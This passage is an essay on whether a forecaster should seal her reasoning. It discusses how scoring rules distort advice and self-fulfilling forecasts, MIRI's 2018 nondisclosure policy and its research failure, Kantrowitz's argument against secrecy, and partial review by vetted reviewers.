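Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they both believe that a pause would delay new medicines by a year and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3 percent to 2. If one considers a catastrophe 50 times as bad as the delay, the reduction is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 delays to that person, who rejects the pause. If the other considers it 500 times as bad, the reduction is worth five delays, and that person supports the pause. No forecasting record can settle this disagreement. If the analyst gives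 the foundation her probabilities for each action, it can apply its own values. If she can reveal only the word "pause", the foundation has to accept her values along with her forecasts.

Good advice can also worsen a forecasting record. Suppose she gives a 60 percent chance of widespread successful attacks on hospitals, the foundation repairs them all, and the attacks fail. She scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.16 she would have scored if the foundation had ignored her and the attacks had succeeded. This kind of scoring therefore favors advisers whose warnings are ignored. She can reduce the problem by forecasting only for hospitals that the foundation won't help, as she did in 2026, or by forecasting attempted attacks, which repairs affect less. She could also seal one forecast for each choice the foundation might make, but the forecast for the choice it rejected could never be scored.

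Publishing a forecast can make it come true as well. Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing if a famous analyst says that it has no chance of failing, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast raises the true chance by 0.6 points. If she says 50 percent, the chance becomes 20 + 30 = 50 percent. Her forecast is accurate, and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she says 100 percent, the chance becomes 80 percent, and she expects

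0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

When a forecast can influence whether a bank fails, the forecaster can improve her score by exaggerating the risk, which also makes the bank more likely to fail. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, shows more generally that when a forecast influences the event it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster believes.

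Sealing prevents this as long as nobody learns the forecast. But she may still influence the event in other ways, such as by lobbying against a law she has predicted will fail. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which encourage forecasters to take actions that benefit the client. To design such a rule, the client has to know which outcomes it prefers, and it can't know that if the question is secret.

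### MIRI's closed research

Sealing also delays criticism. If an argument stays sealed until 2040, everyone who acts on its advice before then relies on any mistake in it, even one that a reader could have found in an afternoon. An impressive record makes this worse, because more people will act on the advice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, accepted this drawback. It studies alignment, the problem of building advanced AI that does what people intend. In November 2018 it adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction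 it had yet seen to worries about openness.

MIRI had several reasons for keeping its research private. A theory of how to aim an AI at a chosen goal might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to know in advance where an insight will lead. Probability theory alone can't recognize cats in photographs, for example, but it was central to discovering systems that can. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet judged safe to share, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to others, who could wait for the finished theory, just as physicists can use Maxwell's equations without reading Faraday's notebooks. It could still publish later, once it understood the risks better.

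It expected the drawbacks to be substantial. Recruiting would be harder, outside researchers would give less feedback, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

Two years later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research the institute's leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's work remained private. Malo (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that, after two more years of looking for better plans, the institute began to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

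The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. The problem is very hard, and MIRI was also pessimistic about most alignment proposals that others had published. It had found that outsiders often misunderstood the papers it did publish, so it may not have lost much useful criticism. It also announced the failure itself, which is some evidence that it wasn't using secrecy to hide bad results.

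But outside experts who had seen the research might have helped Soares work out why it failed, and they still can't help because they haven't seen it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Other researchers may therefore repeat MIRI's mistakes. If MIRI had sealed forecasts in 2018 about what it would achieve by 2020, donors could have learned how well it judged its own prospects, but they could not have used those forecasts to find a flaw in the theory.

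### The case for secrecy

*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarizes a 1989 essay in which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. People in a secret project can't easily bring in outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so they tend to settle it politically, in favor of whatever flatters the people in charge. Waste and corruption also spread because nobody is watching. Secrecy can still work well in a short emergency, because people bring good habits from open work. That would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

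Kantrowitz gave few examples, and the post's author notes that private companies often develop products in secret without failing in this way. A commenter adds cases where secrecy succeeded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before researchers published it. Early nuclear physicists, urged on by Leo Szilard, withheld some of their findings, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Openness has also done harm, since al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. The commenter accepts that secrecy does harm too but sees no sign that organizations such as the NSA have steadily decayed over decades of working in secret.

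These are good reasons to keep some ideas secret, but the NSA employs many mathematicians who can check one another's work. A strategist who works alone has nobody to correct her unless she shows someone her reasoning.

### Showing part of the reasoning

Before the foundation spends anything, it could give her argument to three vetted reviewers, including at least one who has argued against a pause. The reviewers would first write down their own probabilities for what would happen with and without a pause, so that hers could not influence them, and then look for mistakes. They could judge the fourth and fifth premises, that her reasoning led to her forecasts and that it applies to the pause. They could also correct her in time to affect the decision. MIRI similarly reserved the right to share findings with chosen groups.

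Reviewers who pass the same vetting may have the same blind spots, and adding more of them increases the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the secret, the risk is about 6 percent with three reviewers and 45 percent with thirty.

If nobody else can safely read the argument, she can seal forecasts of intermediate indicators, events that should happen early if she is right. For the pause, these might be the results of certain public safety tests in 2037 and 2038. The foundation could hold back most of the money until the results are in. These forecasts would add to the evidence that she is skilled rather than lucky. If a rival with a different explanation forecasts the same tests, comparing their forecasts would also help show whether her reasoning is sound, as with Ana and Ben. But the forecasts would provide little evidence about what a pause would do.

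She could also publish her conclusion without her methods, as the people in Kokotajlo's question could have done. If she openly recommends the pause but seals her reasons, critics can still point out that it would delay medicines, that one country would refuse to join, or that a less disruptive measure would work as well. This helps test the sixth premise, that the action is good, because many objections about downsides and values don't depend on the secret. It doesn't help anyone judge the hidden reasoning, and naming the line of research may show rivals where to look.
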